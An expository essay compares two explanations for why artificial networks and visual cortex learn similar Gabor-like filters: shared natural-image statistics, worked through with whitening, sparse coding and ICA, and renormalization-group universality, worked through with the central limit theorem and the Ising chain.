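# Why neural networks learn the same features: shared data statistics or renormalization-style universality

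## Gabor-like filters and two explanations for why they recur

Artificial neural networks are programs built from many simple units joined by numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in the network's activations, responds to. Networks often learn similar features even when they differ in their initial random weights, design or training images, which is called feature convergence. The standard example comes from vision. Many networks trained on photographs acquire units that respond to an edge or bar at a particular orientation, position and scale. Neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to much the same patterns.

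One explanation is that the networks and the cortex process similar images under similar limits and so arrive at similar solutions, as unrelated animals do in convergent evolution. The other comes from physics, where very different materials can behave identically at large scales because their microscopic differences stop mattering.

### Simple cells and the Gabor function

The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single V1 neurons while projecting light and dark bars onto a screen in front of an animal. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* recounts that most of the neurons responded selectively to bars in a particular region of visual space and at a preferred orientation. Hubel and Wiesel called some of these neurons simple cells. *Orientation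 selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor* lists their criteria: a simple cell has distinct regions where light excites it and where light inhibits it, it sums light across those regions roughly linearly, and the excitation and inhibition cancel in diffuse light. They called neurons that did not meet these criteria complex cells, whose responses depend much less on the bar's exact position.

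Because a simple cell adds roughly linearly, a map of weights describes it well. If $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the image at each point and $\psi(x,y)$ is the cell's weight there, positive where light excites and negative where it inhibits, the response is approximately

$$z=\int I(x,y)\,\psi(x,y)\,dx\,dy .$$

The map $\psi$ is the cell's receptive field (the same term also covers the region of the input that drives the cell), and a device that computes such a weighted sum is a linear filter. For many simple cells the map looks like a few parallel stripes, alternately positive and negative, that fade out towards the sides. The usual formula for that pattern is the Gabor function, a sinusoid multiplied by a Gaussian bump:

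$$G(x,y)=A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x'+\phi)$$

$$x'=(x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta .$$

The filter is centred at $(x_0,y_0)$, and $\theta$ rotates the whole pattern so that $x'$ runs across the stripes and $y'$ runs along them. The widths $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set how quickly the pattern fades in each direction. The spatial frequency $f$ is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance, which for an eye usually means per degree of visual angle. The phase $\phi$ shifts the stripes relative to the Gaussian bump. At $\phi=0$ a stripe sits in the middle and the filter is symmetric, which suits detecting a bar. At $\phi=\pi/2$ one side is positive and the other negative, which suits detecting an edge. The amplitude $A$ sets the overall strength. A filter close to this form is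 called Gabor-like. It is localized, oriented, and band-pass, meaning that it responds to spatial frequencies around $f$ and only weakly to much coarser or finer patterns.

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, compared this description with real neurons by measuring the maps directly in macaque monkeys. He presented a sequence of gratings that varied in frequency, orientation and phase, measured how strongly each neuron's response correlated with each grating, and summed the gratings weighted by those correlations. The method needs very steady eyes, since he estimated that a movement of two minutes of arc would shift the phase of a typical cell by 48 degrees. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements because they weren't stable enough, and kept 70.

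Gabor functions fitted the 70 maps well. To compare only the filters' shapes, Ringach expressed the two widths in units of the stripe period, $n_x=\sigma_x f$ and $n_y=\sigma_y f$. These numbers stay the same when a filter is shifted, rotated or uniformly scaled. The cells lay roughly along a single curve in the plane of $n_x$ and $n_y$, running from fields with several long stripes to round blobs with little preference for any orientation. Such blobs are common in monkey V1.

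A Gabor function has eight adjustable parameters, and it can also produce a blob if the envelope is narrow compared with a stripe. A good Gabor fit therefore does not by itself show that a neuron detects oriented edges; the fitted values have to show it. The fit itself may also be unreliable. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features*, which applies the same formula to the receptive fields of a computer model, describes its fitting procedure as not very reliable and drops the poor fits. Gabor-like filters are also not unique to simple cells. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* gives an example of a complex-type cell in area 17 (V1) whose reconstructed filter a Gabor function fits very well.

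### The first layer of an image network

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each. In a fully connected network, every first-layer unit has its own weight for every one of those numbers. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that at higher resolutions this makes training unacceptably slow and leads to overfitting. A convolutional network uses small filters instead. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a patch of, say, 5 × 5 pixels (the integral above, with pixels in place of points), and repeats this with the same weights at each position across the image. The output is a feature map, which records where the filter's pattern occurred and how strongly. Later layers apply further filters to the feature maps.

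First-layer filters are easier to compare with the brain than deeper ones because they act on raw pixels, so one can display their weights as small images beside receptive fields from V1. Deeper filters act on the outputs of other filters, so their weights can't be read directly as pictures of the input.

The usual example is AlexNet, the image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2012. Its first layer applies 96 filters, or kernels, to images of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers. Each kernel has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, all learned in training. *GaborNet* (Alekseev and Bobe, 2019) reproduces the 96 kernels and describes the first layers of deep networks trained on real-life images as mostly Gabor-like.

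Some of the resemblance to V1 is built in. Studies of the visual cortex inspired the local connections in convolutional networks, so small, local filters are expected. But the design does not determine the stripes or their orientations and frequencies, since an 11 × 11 kernel could just as well hold a checkerboard or noise.

Alekseev and Bobe also constrained every first-layer filter to be a Gabor function, so that training adjusted only the function's parameters. On a dataset of cat and dog photographs, the constrained network was well ahead of the ordinary one in test accuracy at epoch 90 (79.2% against 72.6%). On ImageNet, the large photograph collection used for AlexNet, the two were nearly equal, at 56.0% for the constrained network and 56.7% for the ordinary one. Gabor functions therefore work well enough as first-layer filters, at least in AlexNet, but this doesn't explain why a network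 without the constraint learns them.

Training does not always produce Gabor-like filters. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) examined first-layer filters under four learning rules and in an untrained network, using CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images. All five sets of filters showed patches of opposed colours instead of oriented stripes. A score for how sharply each filter's frequency spectrum peaks averaged 1.99 under backpropagation, the standard training method, and 1.73 for the random filters, with standard deviations of about 0.5 in both cases. The same description fits the trained and untrained filters, which suggests to me that training changed this layer too little for the images to have shaped it much.

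Training had probably done little to shape these filters. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, used the same images and got a different result. They converted the images to grey and put a single learned 11 × 11 filter in front of the network, by analogy with the relay station between eye and cortex. Training turned that filter into a round centre-surround pattern, and the 64 filters of the next layer became approximately Gabor functions. The two studies differ in colour, in the extra filter and in the rest of the network, so comparing them doesn't reveal which difference was responsible. The comparison does show that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters only under some conditions.

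Some newer networks use depthwise filters, each of which acts on one feature map at a time, so its spatial pattern is easy to inspect at any depth. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes work that sorted millions of these filters and found a few classes, which resemble Gaussian bumps and their derivatives, regardless of the layer, architecture or type of training data. The first derivative of a Gaussian has one positive and one negative lobe and looks much like an edge-detecting Gabor function with few stripes. The recurring filters therefore form a family of shapes, and the Gabor function is a convenient formula for some of them.

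### Three levels of agreement

"The two systems learned the same features" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The weakest claim about filters is that two layers have the same sensitivity to spatial frequencies. A layer's sensitivity to a grating is the sum of its filters' squared response strengths, $S(k)=\sum_i|\hat w_i(k)|^2$, where $\hat w_i$ is the Fourier transform of filter $i$ and $k$ is the grating's frequency and orientation. Two layers agree at this level if their totals match at every $k$, but layers with different filters can have the same totals. For example, if a layer's vertical filter $w_1$ and horizontal filter $w_2$ are replaced with $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$, $S(k)$ stays the same, but the layer now contains two plaids and no oriented filters.

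A stricter claim is that the individual units are the same. Each unit in one system must match a unit in the other that has the same filter or, deeper in a network, the same responses to the same images. The order of the units may differ, because their numbering is arbitrary, but a unit can't be matched to a mixture of units, so the plaids fail this test.

The third claim is that the two systems carry the same usable information, meaning that whatever a simple decoder, typically a weighted sum of the units' responses, can extract from one, it can also extract from the other. The plaids meet this standard because adding and subtracting their two responses recovers the originals. Systems can carry the same usable information even if their frequency sensitivities differ. If one system amplifies fine detail tenfold, a decoder can divide by ten, provided that noise has not obscured the signal.

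In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) survey reports of similar representations across initializations, architectures and training objectives, including several that find similarity down to individual neurons. They add that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how similarity is measured, and that the extent of the match between artificial and biological networks remains controversial. The likeness between AlexNet's kernels and macaque receptive fields falls somewhere between the first two levels. Both contain filters of the same family, which can be seen without pairing particular kernels with particular neurons.

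### The two explanations

The shared-constraints explanation is modelled on convergent evolution. Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina, although their last common ancestor had none. Light obeys the same laws for both, and few arrangements of living tissue form a sharp image. The eyes differ where optics allows more than one design. For example, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells in vertebrates and behind them in cephalopods. On this view, networks and cortex share features because their data, architecture, objective and training method are alike in the respects that matter. In both photographs and the scenes a monkey sees, neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness except at edges, which occur at many orientations. A system that processes such images through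 small windows, and benefits from describing them compactly, may have few good options. Sparse coding, which describes each patch of an image with only a few active units, does produce oriented filters.

The renormalization explanation is based on an analogy with fluids. The difference between liquid and vapour disappears at a critical point, which is about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres for water and about 31 °C and 73 atmospheres for carbon dioxide. Just below the critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks as a power of the distance from that temperature. The exponent is about 0.33 for both fluids, even though their molecules have different shapes and attract one another differently. Physicists explain this with the renormalization group (RG), a procedure that describes a system at coarser and coarser scales and tracks how the description changes. As the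 scale grows, the molecular differences shrink and the descriptions of different fluids approach the same fixed point, a description that further coarsening leaves unchanged. In the analogy, the initial weights and the fine details of architecture and data correspond to the molecular differences, and the features that networks share correspond to the exponent.

Both explanations allow many details to differ without affecting the result, so people can accept both at once. Simon and colleagues offer RG and convergent evolution as two apt analogies in a footnote. In their main text they lean towards the data explanation, writing that recent evidence may trace the universality of representations to universal structure in data. The RG explanation is harder to establish, because its proponents must identify a coarse-graining step for networks and show that differences between networks shrink under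 it.

"Universality" means less in interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute, than it does in physics. Interpretability researchers use the word for the observation that similar features recur. *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of image networks, claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them.) Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, uses the word in the same sense in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, where he wonders whether the same things might form in humans. Physicists use it for the observation together with its explanation. They place two fluids in one universality class because the fluids flow to the same fixed point. Finding the same edge detector in ten networks would therefore establish universality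 in Olah's sense without settling whether it holds in the physicists' sense.

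## Efficient coding: deriving filters from natural image statistics

According to the shared-constraints explanation, the filters in V1 follow from the statistics of natural scenes and a few requirements on a good code. If so, researchers should be able to calculate the filters from photographs, without recording from neurons. Several groups did this in the 1990s and obtained localized, oriented, band-pass filters. It is less clear how much of that result comes from the photographs and how much from the requirements.

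### Redundancy in photographs

Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similarly bright, so an eye that signalled the brightness of every point separately would send mostly redundant information. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* credits Attneave, an early theorist of vision, with pointing out this redundancy. Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory systems remove such redundancy within the limits of their resources.

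Horace Barlow proposed a version of efficient coding called redundancy reduction, in which each feature detector responds as independently of the others as possible. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) starts from his remark that edges are "suspicious coincidences". Many pixels along an edge change brightness together, far more often than they would by chance, and one edge detector can represent all of those changes.

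The simplest redundancy in natural images is the correlation between pairs of pixels. These correlations are the image's second-order statistics. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the power spectrum, which gives the variance at each spatial frequency $f$, contains the same information as the correlations between all pairs of pixels. In natural images, power falls off roughly as $1/f^2$, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. Researchers connect this pattern with scenes looking statistically alike at different magnifications.

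### Whitening two pixels

Whitening is a linear transformation that makes outputs uncorrelated and equal in variance. Two pixels are enough to show how it works. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.9:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and the difference $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ are uncorrelated. Their variances are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, which are $1+0.9=1.9$ and $1-0.9=0.1$. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives both unit variance, so the sum gets a gain of $1/\sqrt{1.9}\approx0.73$ and the difference a gain of $1/\sqrt{0.1}\approx3.16$. Whitening therefore reduces the signal the pixels share and amplifies the small difference between them. If the brightnesses are Gaussian, the original pixels share about 1.2 bits of information and the two outputs share none.

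In a full image, gratings replace the sum and the difference. The gain for each grating is one over the square root of its power, so with a $1/f^2$ power spectrum the gain is proportional to frequency.

That growth has to stop because real receptors are noisy. Suppose each pixel also carries independent noise of variance 0.1. The noise in the difference channel is now as strong as the signal, and a gain of 3.16 amplifies both. Atick and Redlich therefore included noise in their theory of early vision, which lowers the gain wherever the signal is weak. A simple version of the idea multiplies each gain by the signal's share of the total variance in its channel. That share is 0.95 for the sum, whose gain falls from 0.73 to 0.69, and 0.5 for the difference, whose gain falls from 3.16 to 1.58.

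The resulting filters for images have an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround, like the receptive fields of ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals out of the retina. Without the noise term, the centre shrinks to a single pixel. Bell and Sejnowski questioned treating high frequencies as noise. They pointed out that photoreceptors can detect single photons, and that sharp edges contain many weak high-frequency components.

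### The rotation that whitening leaves open

The sum and the difference are not the only whitened pair. Another is

$$z_1=1.94\,x_1-1.22\,x_2,\qquad z_2=-1.22\,x_1+1.94\,x_2 .$$

These outputs also have variance 1 and correlation 0, but each one now belongs to a pixel and subtracts its neighbour, like a tiny centre-surround cell. To get them, one adds and subtracts the earlier two outputs and divides by $\sqrt2$. The general rule takes one line. If the matrix $W$ whitens, so that $W\Sigma W^\top=I$, and $U$ is any rotation (or reflection), then

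$$(UW)\,\Sigma\,(UW)^\top=U\,I\,U^\top=I .$$

So $UW$ whitens as well. For patches of 12 × 12 pixels there are 144 outputs, and such a rotation has 10,296 free angles.

Bell and Sejnowski worked out two special cases for photographs. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the filters to be orthogonal and gives gratings that cover the whole patch. Requiring the matrix $W$ to be symmetric instead makes every filter a small centre-surround spot. Gabor-like filters correspond to another rotation, which nothing in the covariance matrix favours. Models that used only second-order statistics produced local, oriented filters only when their builders added outside constraints that selected for them.

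The spectrum fixes a whitening layer's total sensitivity $S(k)$, because $W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}$ for every rotation. Two noise-free whitening systems that see the same images must therefore agree in total sensitivity, one of the levels of agreement set out earlier, but their individual filters can differ.

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field computed the principal components of 8 × 8 patches from natural scenes. The first few looked oriented, but edges weren't needed to produce them, because noise with the same amplitude spectrum and scrambled phases, which contains no edges, gave components that looked identical.

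### Sparse coding

An edge is a sum of many gratings whose phases line up at one place. The power spectrum gives the strength of each grating but not its phase. Scrambling the phases of a photograph turns it into something like noise, whereas flattening its spectrum leaves the picture recognizable. The phase alignment that produces edges is therefore higher-order structure, which a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance would lack.

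Olshausen and Field looked for a code that exploits this structure. They described each image patch $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i(x,y)$, called basis functions, with coefficients $a_i$ that change from patch to patch, and they minimized

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The bracket is the difference between the patch and its reconstruction, so minimizing its square preserves information about the image. $S$ penalizes activity. They tried $|x|$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $-e^{-x^2}$ for it and got similar results. $\sigma$ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the squared error.

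The penalty favours sparse codes, in which a few coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero. For example, if two coefficients have squares that sum to 1 and $\sigma=1$, the penalty $\log(1+x^2)$ adds up to 0.69 when one coefficient is 1 and the other is 0, but to 0.81 when both are 0.71. A set of basis functions therefore incurs a lower penalty if individual functions match structures that often occur in the images.

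Training alternates between two steps. For each patch, the program finds the coefficients that minimize $E$ while the basis functions stay fixed. It then changes the basis functions slightly in the direction that lowers $E$, averaged over many patches. Olshausen and Field also repeatedly rescaled each basis function so that all coefficients had equal variance. Without such a rule, $E$ has a trivial solution in which the basis functions grow without limit and the coefficients shrink towards zero.

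They took 16 × 16 patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. Before training, they filtered the photographs with a gain of $f e^{-(f/f_0)^4}$, where $f_0$ was 200 cycles per picture. The factor $f$ whitens a $1/f^2$ spectrum and the exponential removes the finest detail, so the filter had removed most of the second-order correlations before learning began. The 192 basis functions started as random numbers and settled after about 400,000 patch presentations.

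Nearly all of the basis functions became localized, oriented and band-pass. Their frequency bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves (an octave is a factor of two in frequency), and their length-to-width ratio averaged 1.3. For simple cells, Olshausen and Field reported a bandwidth of about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2. They called the values "reasonably similar", which seems fair, though the basis functions are somewhat stubbier than the cells' receptive fields. Mapping each model unit's response with small spots gave receptive fields very similar to the basis functions.

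### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski got edge filters out of Barlow's requirement directly, without a sparseness penalty. They assumed that each patch $x$ is a mixture $x=As$ of statistically independent causes $s$, and looked for a matrix of filters $W$ whose outputs $u=Wx$ recover those causes. Independence means that the joint probability distribution is a product,

$$p(u_1,\dots,u_N)=\prod_i p_i(u_i),$$

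which is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. For Gaussian data the two conditions coincide, and every rotation of a whitening solution is equally good. For other data, independence can single out a rotation, which is what independent component analysis (ICA) exploits.

Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped function, $y_i=1/(1+e^{-u_i})$, and changes $W$ to maximize the joint entropy of the $y_i$. These values lie between 0 and 1, so their joint entropy is highest when they fill the unit cube evenly, which requires each $y_i$ to be uniformly distributed and independent of the others. The S-shaped function has to suit the data, and this one suits sparse outputs, so the algorithm implicitly assumes sparseness, as Bell and Sejnowski acknowledged.

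They trained on 17,595 whitened patches of 12 × 12 pixels, taken from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar subjects. Most of the 144 filters came out localized and oriented. Random starting weights gave qualitatively the same result, so in this case at least, separate training runs converged for a known reason. They measured sparseness by kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a distribution with a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis averaged 10.04 for the ICA filters, 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for the centre-surround filters.

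*The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (Loxley, 2013) derives the ICA learning rule as the special case of sparse coding with no noise and as many basis functions as input dimensions. Preprocessing explains part of the remaining difference between the two methods' results. Bell and Sejnowski's patterns, unlike Olshausen and Field's, did not cover a range of scales, but when Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's filtered images, they got localized Gabor patches at several scales.

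### Comparison with macaque simple cells

A year later, van Hateren and van der Schaaf quantified the resemblance in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. They photographed 4,212 scenes in woods, open country and towns, and ran ICA many times, each time on 120,000 patches of 18 × 18 pixels from 100 to 120 consecutive pictures. They compared the distributions of filter properties with published measurements from macaque V1.

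| Property | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Frequency bandwidth | no significant difference (p > 0.26) |
| Orientation bandwidth | no significant difference (p > 0.18) |
| Length | no significant difference in shape of distribution (p > 0.68) |
| Length-to-width ratio | no significant difference (p > 0.47) |
| Preferred spatial frequency | strong mismatch (p < 0.001) |

These agreements are weaker evidence than a list of them suggests. Finding no difference does not prove a match, and the error bars included the variation between sets of photographs, which made a difference harder to find. For length, van Hateren and van der Schaaf also stretched the computed curve to fit the data, because their pixels did not correspond to a fixed size in a monkey's visual field. Still, the bandwidths and the length-to-width ratio needed no such adjustment, and an arbitrary set of filters would have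 been unlikely to match the data on all of them.

Simple cells prefer a wide range of spatial frequencies, whereas the ICA filters cluster near the finest scale the pixel grid allows. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought this mismatch probably arose because the analysis left out time. A preliminary analysis of video produced many filters for coarse patterns, and these were associated with fast movement.

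### How much redundancy do oriented filters remove?

If simple cells are oriented because orientation reduces redundancy, oriented filters ought to remove a good deal of it. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much. Their main yardstick was multi-information,

$$I(u)=\sum_i H(u_i)-H(u_1,\dots,u_N),$$

where $H$ is entropy. It is zero when the outputs are independent, and it is the quantity that ICA minimizes. As a baseline they whitened the patches and applied a random rotation, which gives filters with no recognizable shape.

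On greyscale patches of 7 × 7 pixels, random whitening removed 3.13 bits of redundancy per output, and ICA removed another 0.08 bits, or 2.39% of the total. ICA's share was 3.20% on colour patches and still about 3% on larger patches. Earlier estimates were far higher. Lewicki and Olshausen reported an improvement of 15–20% over traditional filter sets, but their images had already been band-pass filtered, which removes much of the second-order redundancy and makes the rest look larger. Lee and colleagues reported an improvement of more than 100% for colour images. Eichhorn and colleagues used the same colour images, could not reproduce that figure, and published their code.

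They also compared how well different probability models fit the patches. In the best model they tested, the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its distance from the average patch (roughly, its contrast), not on its pattern. That model has two adjustable parameters, whereas the ICA rotation in 48 dimensions has 1,128 angles to set. On greyscale images, coding took 1.94 bits per output with random whitening, 1.85 with ICA and 1.65 with the two-parameter model. So the ICA outputs are far from independent. A high-contrast patch produces strong responses in many filters at once, and no rotation can remove this dependence.

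ICA returns edge filters from random starting weights and from many sets of photographs, so natural images must depart from the two-parameter model in a consistent way. If patches followed the model exactly, every rotation would score the same and ICA would not favor edge filters. The optimum is shallow, but a program with enough patches will still find it. It is much more doubtful that a gain of 2 or 3% could have shaped the cortex, against competing pressures such as wiring length or energy.

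One reply is that the benefit comes from contrast gain control rather than from linear filters. V1 neurons adjust their responses to contrast, roughly by dividing each neuron's activity by that of a pool of others. *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images* accepts that linear receptive fields do little about higher-order redundancy and cites demonstrations that this division reduces it. This supports redundancy reduction as a principle, but it gives less support to the claim that redundancy reduction explains why the filters are oriented, since the good fit of the two-parameter model suggests that dividing out contrast would help whatever the filters look like.

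Another reply is that V1 has many more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, whereas ordinary ICA has exactly as many outputs as inputs. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied codes with more units than input dimensions. The basis functions in such a code overlap and compete to represent each patch. The penalty determines which of them are used, so a unit's response is no longer a fixed weighted sum. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, three kinds of network trained on a million natural patches all learned Gabor-like filters, but this competition made the sparse coding network's units more selective for orientation than those of the other two. Comparing only the linear filters misses this effect. Overcomplete codes are not necessarily more efficient, though. Eichhorn and colleagues note that the early tests found no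 advantage in accuracy for a given number of bits.

### The shapes that early models missed

Van Hateren and van der Schaaf compared one property at a time. Ringach used his macaque maps to compare whole shapes, and found that both ICA and sparse coding predicted filters with more stripes than the real cells had. Neither method produced the round, almost unoriented blobs he had recorded. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf had obtained some unoriented filters, about 30% of the total in their early runs. They left these out because the filters covered only a few pixels and looked like artefacts of the grid. That was probably right, but it shows how easily a preprocessing decision can affect such a comparison.

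Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer responded in 2007 by changing the penalty. Olshausen and Field's penalty grows with the size of each coefficient, so it can stay fairly low even when many units are weakly active. Rehn and Sommer instead limited the number of units that could be active. Trained on natural images, their model produced blobs as well as oriented filters and covered the range of shapes that Ringach had measured.

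This keeps sparse coding viable but weakens the claim that the filters follow from image statistics alone, because a different definition of "sparse" changed the filter shapes even though the photographs were of the same general kind. Rehn and Sommer also knew which shapes they had to explain, so their fit is weaker evidence than a prediction made before the measurements. It is also unclear whether cortex could run any of these algorithms, because their learning rules require each synapse to have information about the receptive fields of many other neurons, some of them far away.

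### Localized filters without an efficiency objective

Image classifiers such as AlexNet learn localized filters although they aren't explicitly trained for sparsity or independence. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) studied how this can happen in a case simple enough to analyse in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*. They trained a small network with ordinary squared error to distinguish two classes of artificial signals. Each signal was a string of numbers in which nearby values were correlated, and the classes differed only in how far the correlations reached.

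For a single unit, they derived an approximate equation for early learning. One term depends only on the covariance and mainly limits the size of the weights. A second term, which depends on how the individual input values are distributed, shapes the weights. If that distribution has sufficiently negative kurtosis, as when values cluster near two extremes, the largest weights grow fastest and the receptive field shrinks to one place. If the kurtosis is sufficiently positive, the weights settle into a wave across the whole input. Simulations matched these predictions, and the results depended almost not at all on the starting weights.

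Localized filters can therefore emerge without an explicit efficiency objective, but they require suitable non-Gaussian structure in the data. Lufkin and colleagues showed that some strongly non-Gaussian data lack this structure. They studied elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. They proved, under a mild condition on the correlations, that networks trained on such data learn wave-shaped filters instead of localized ones, and their simulations agreed. The two-parameter model of Eichhorn and colleagues belongs to this family, so a network of this kind trained on images drawn from that model should not develop localized filters, however well the model fits photographs by the usual measures.

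The learning rule also matters. On data with strongly positive kurtosis, ICA produced localized filters, while the networks learned waves. Lufkin and colleagues did not train on natural images, and their filters lacked the orientation selectivity of Gabor functions.

### What comes from the images and what from the objective

Before turning to photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the same objective on artificial images made of a few active pixels, a few gratings or a few Gabor functions. In each case, their program recovered the components used to make the images. The sparseness penalty therefore does not by itself determine that the filters will be Gabor functions. Photographs lead to Gabor-like filters because they contain short stretches of edge.

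Smaller changes to the training images have smaller effects on the filters. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf got visibly different filters from pictures of a reedy waterside and of the inside of a wood, although both sets were oriented and localized. Loxley forced every basis function to be a Gabor function and let sparse coding adjust only its parameters. Size, length-to-width ratio and spatial frequency moved to characteristic, strongly correlated values, but learning orientation and phase appeared to bring no benefit. Natural images thus determine how stripe spacing scales with filter size, but they did little to make Loxley's model favour one orientation over another.

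Some apparent regularities come from neither shared data statistics nor universality. The square pixel grid caused much of the excess of horizontal and vertical filters that van Hateren and van der Schaaf found. When they rotated every patch by a random angle, so that horizons and tree trunks no longer gave the images a preferred direction, the excess shrank but did not disappear.

The filters a system learns depend on its objective as well as its images. On the same photographs, PCA produces gratings, symmetric whitening produces spots and ICA produces edge filters, even though all three remove every pairwise correlation. Two systems trained on the same images will therefore learn the same filters only if their objectives also respond to higher-order structure in similar enough ways. Even the choice between two sparseness penalties determines whether blobs appear among the edge detectors.

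## Renormalization: universality in physics and the claims for neural networks

If the renormalization explanation is right, many details, such as the choice of sparseness penalty, should have no lasting effect on the features a network learns. Physicists can often calculate which details of a system lose their influence and how quickly. Several groups have looked for a similar calculation for neural networks.

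### The central limit theorem as an RG flow

An RG step consists of coarse-graining followed by rescaling, and the central limit theorem contains both. Take two independent copies of a random variable, add them, and divide by $\sqrt2$:

$$X'=\frac{X_1+X_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The addition coarse-grains by replacing two numbers with one. The division then rescales the sum, because otherwise the variance would double at every step and the distribution could never converge.

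The distribution's cumulants show what the step does. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. When the variance is 1, the third is the skewness, which measures asymmetry, and the fourth is the excess kurtosis, which Bell and Sejnowski used to measure sparseness. Cumulants of independent variables add, and dividing a variable by $\sqrt2$ divides its $n$-th cumulant by $2^{n/2}$, so

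$$\kappa_n'=2\cdot2^{-n/2}\,\kappa_n=2^{\,1-n/2}\,\kappa_n .$$

The mean grows by a factor of 1.41 at each step, which makes it relevant. The variance stays the same, so physicists call it marginal. Skewness is multiplied by 0.71 and excess kurtosis by 0.5, so both are irrelevant. Higher cumulants shrink even faster.

For example, an exponential variable with its mean removed has a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. Ten steps combine 1,024 copies and reduce these values to 0.06 and 0.006. A uniform variable starts with a skewness of 0 and an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and after ten steps its excess kurtosis is −0.001. Both variables are now almost Gaussian, despite their very different starting shapes. A Gaussian with mean zero is the fixed point because all its cumulants above the second are zero.

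The mean has to be exactly zero for this to work. A mean of 0.01, in units of the standard deviation, grows to 0.32 in ten steps and keeps growing. Similarly, physicists must tune the temperature and pressure precisely to bring a fluid to its critical point, but they don't have to adjust the shapes of its molecules.

Not every distribution flows to the Gaussian. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. The sum of two independent copies has to be divided by 2, instead of $\sqrt2$, to recover the original distribution, so the Cauchy distribution is a different fixed point. Convergence to the Gaussian also requires the summed variables to be independent, or nearly so, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

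Skewness, kurtosis and the other irrelevant quantities in this example are higher-order statistics, which ICA needs to choose edge filters over other whitening filters. A flow like this one would therefore erase the structure that distinguishes edge filters. An RG account of edge detectors needs a different flow that preserves this structure.

### Critical exponents and universality classes

In the Ising model of a magnet, each site $i$ of a lattice holds a spin $v_i$ that points up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). The probability of a configuration is proportional to $e^{-H}$, where

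$$H=-J\sum_{\langle ij\rangle}v_iv_j$$

adds up the pairs of neighbouring spins. $H$ is the Hamiltonian, or energy function. A larger coupling $J$, which corresponds to a lower temperature, makes neighbours more likely to align.

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, use a one-dimensional chain as a worked example. One coarse-grains the chain by summing over both values of every second spin. For a spin $v_2$ between $v_1$ and $v_3$ this gives

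$$\sum_{v_2=\pm1}e^{Jv_2(v_1+v_3)}=2\cosh\!\big(J(v_1+v_3)\big)\propto e^{J'v_1v_3},\qquad \tanh J'=\tanh^2J .$$

The remaining spins form a chain of the same kind with a weaker coupling. Starting from $J=1$, four steps give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. Any finite coupling flows to the fixed point $J=0$, where the spins do not interact, so a long chain looks disordered at large scales at any nonzero temperature.

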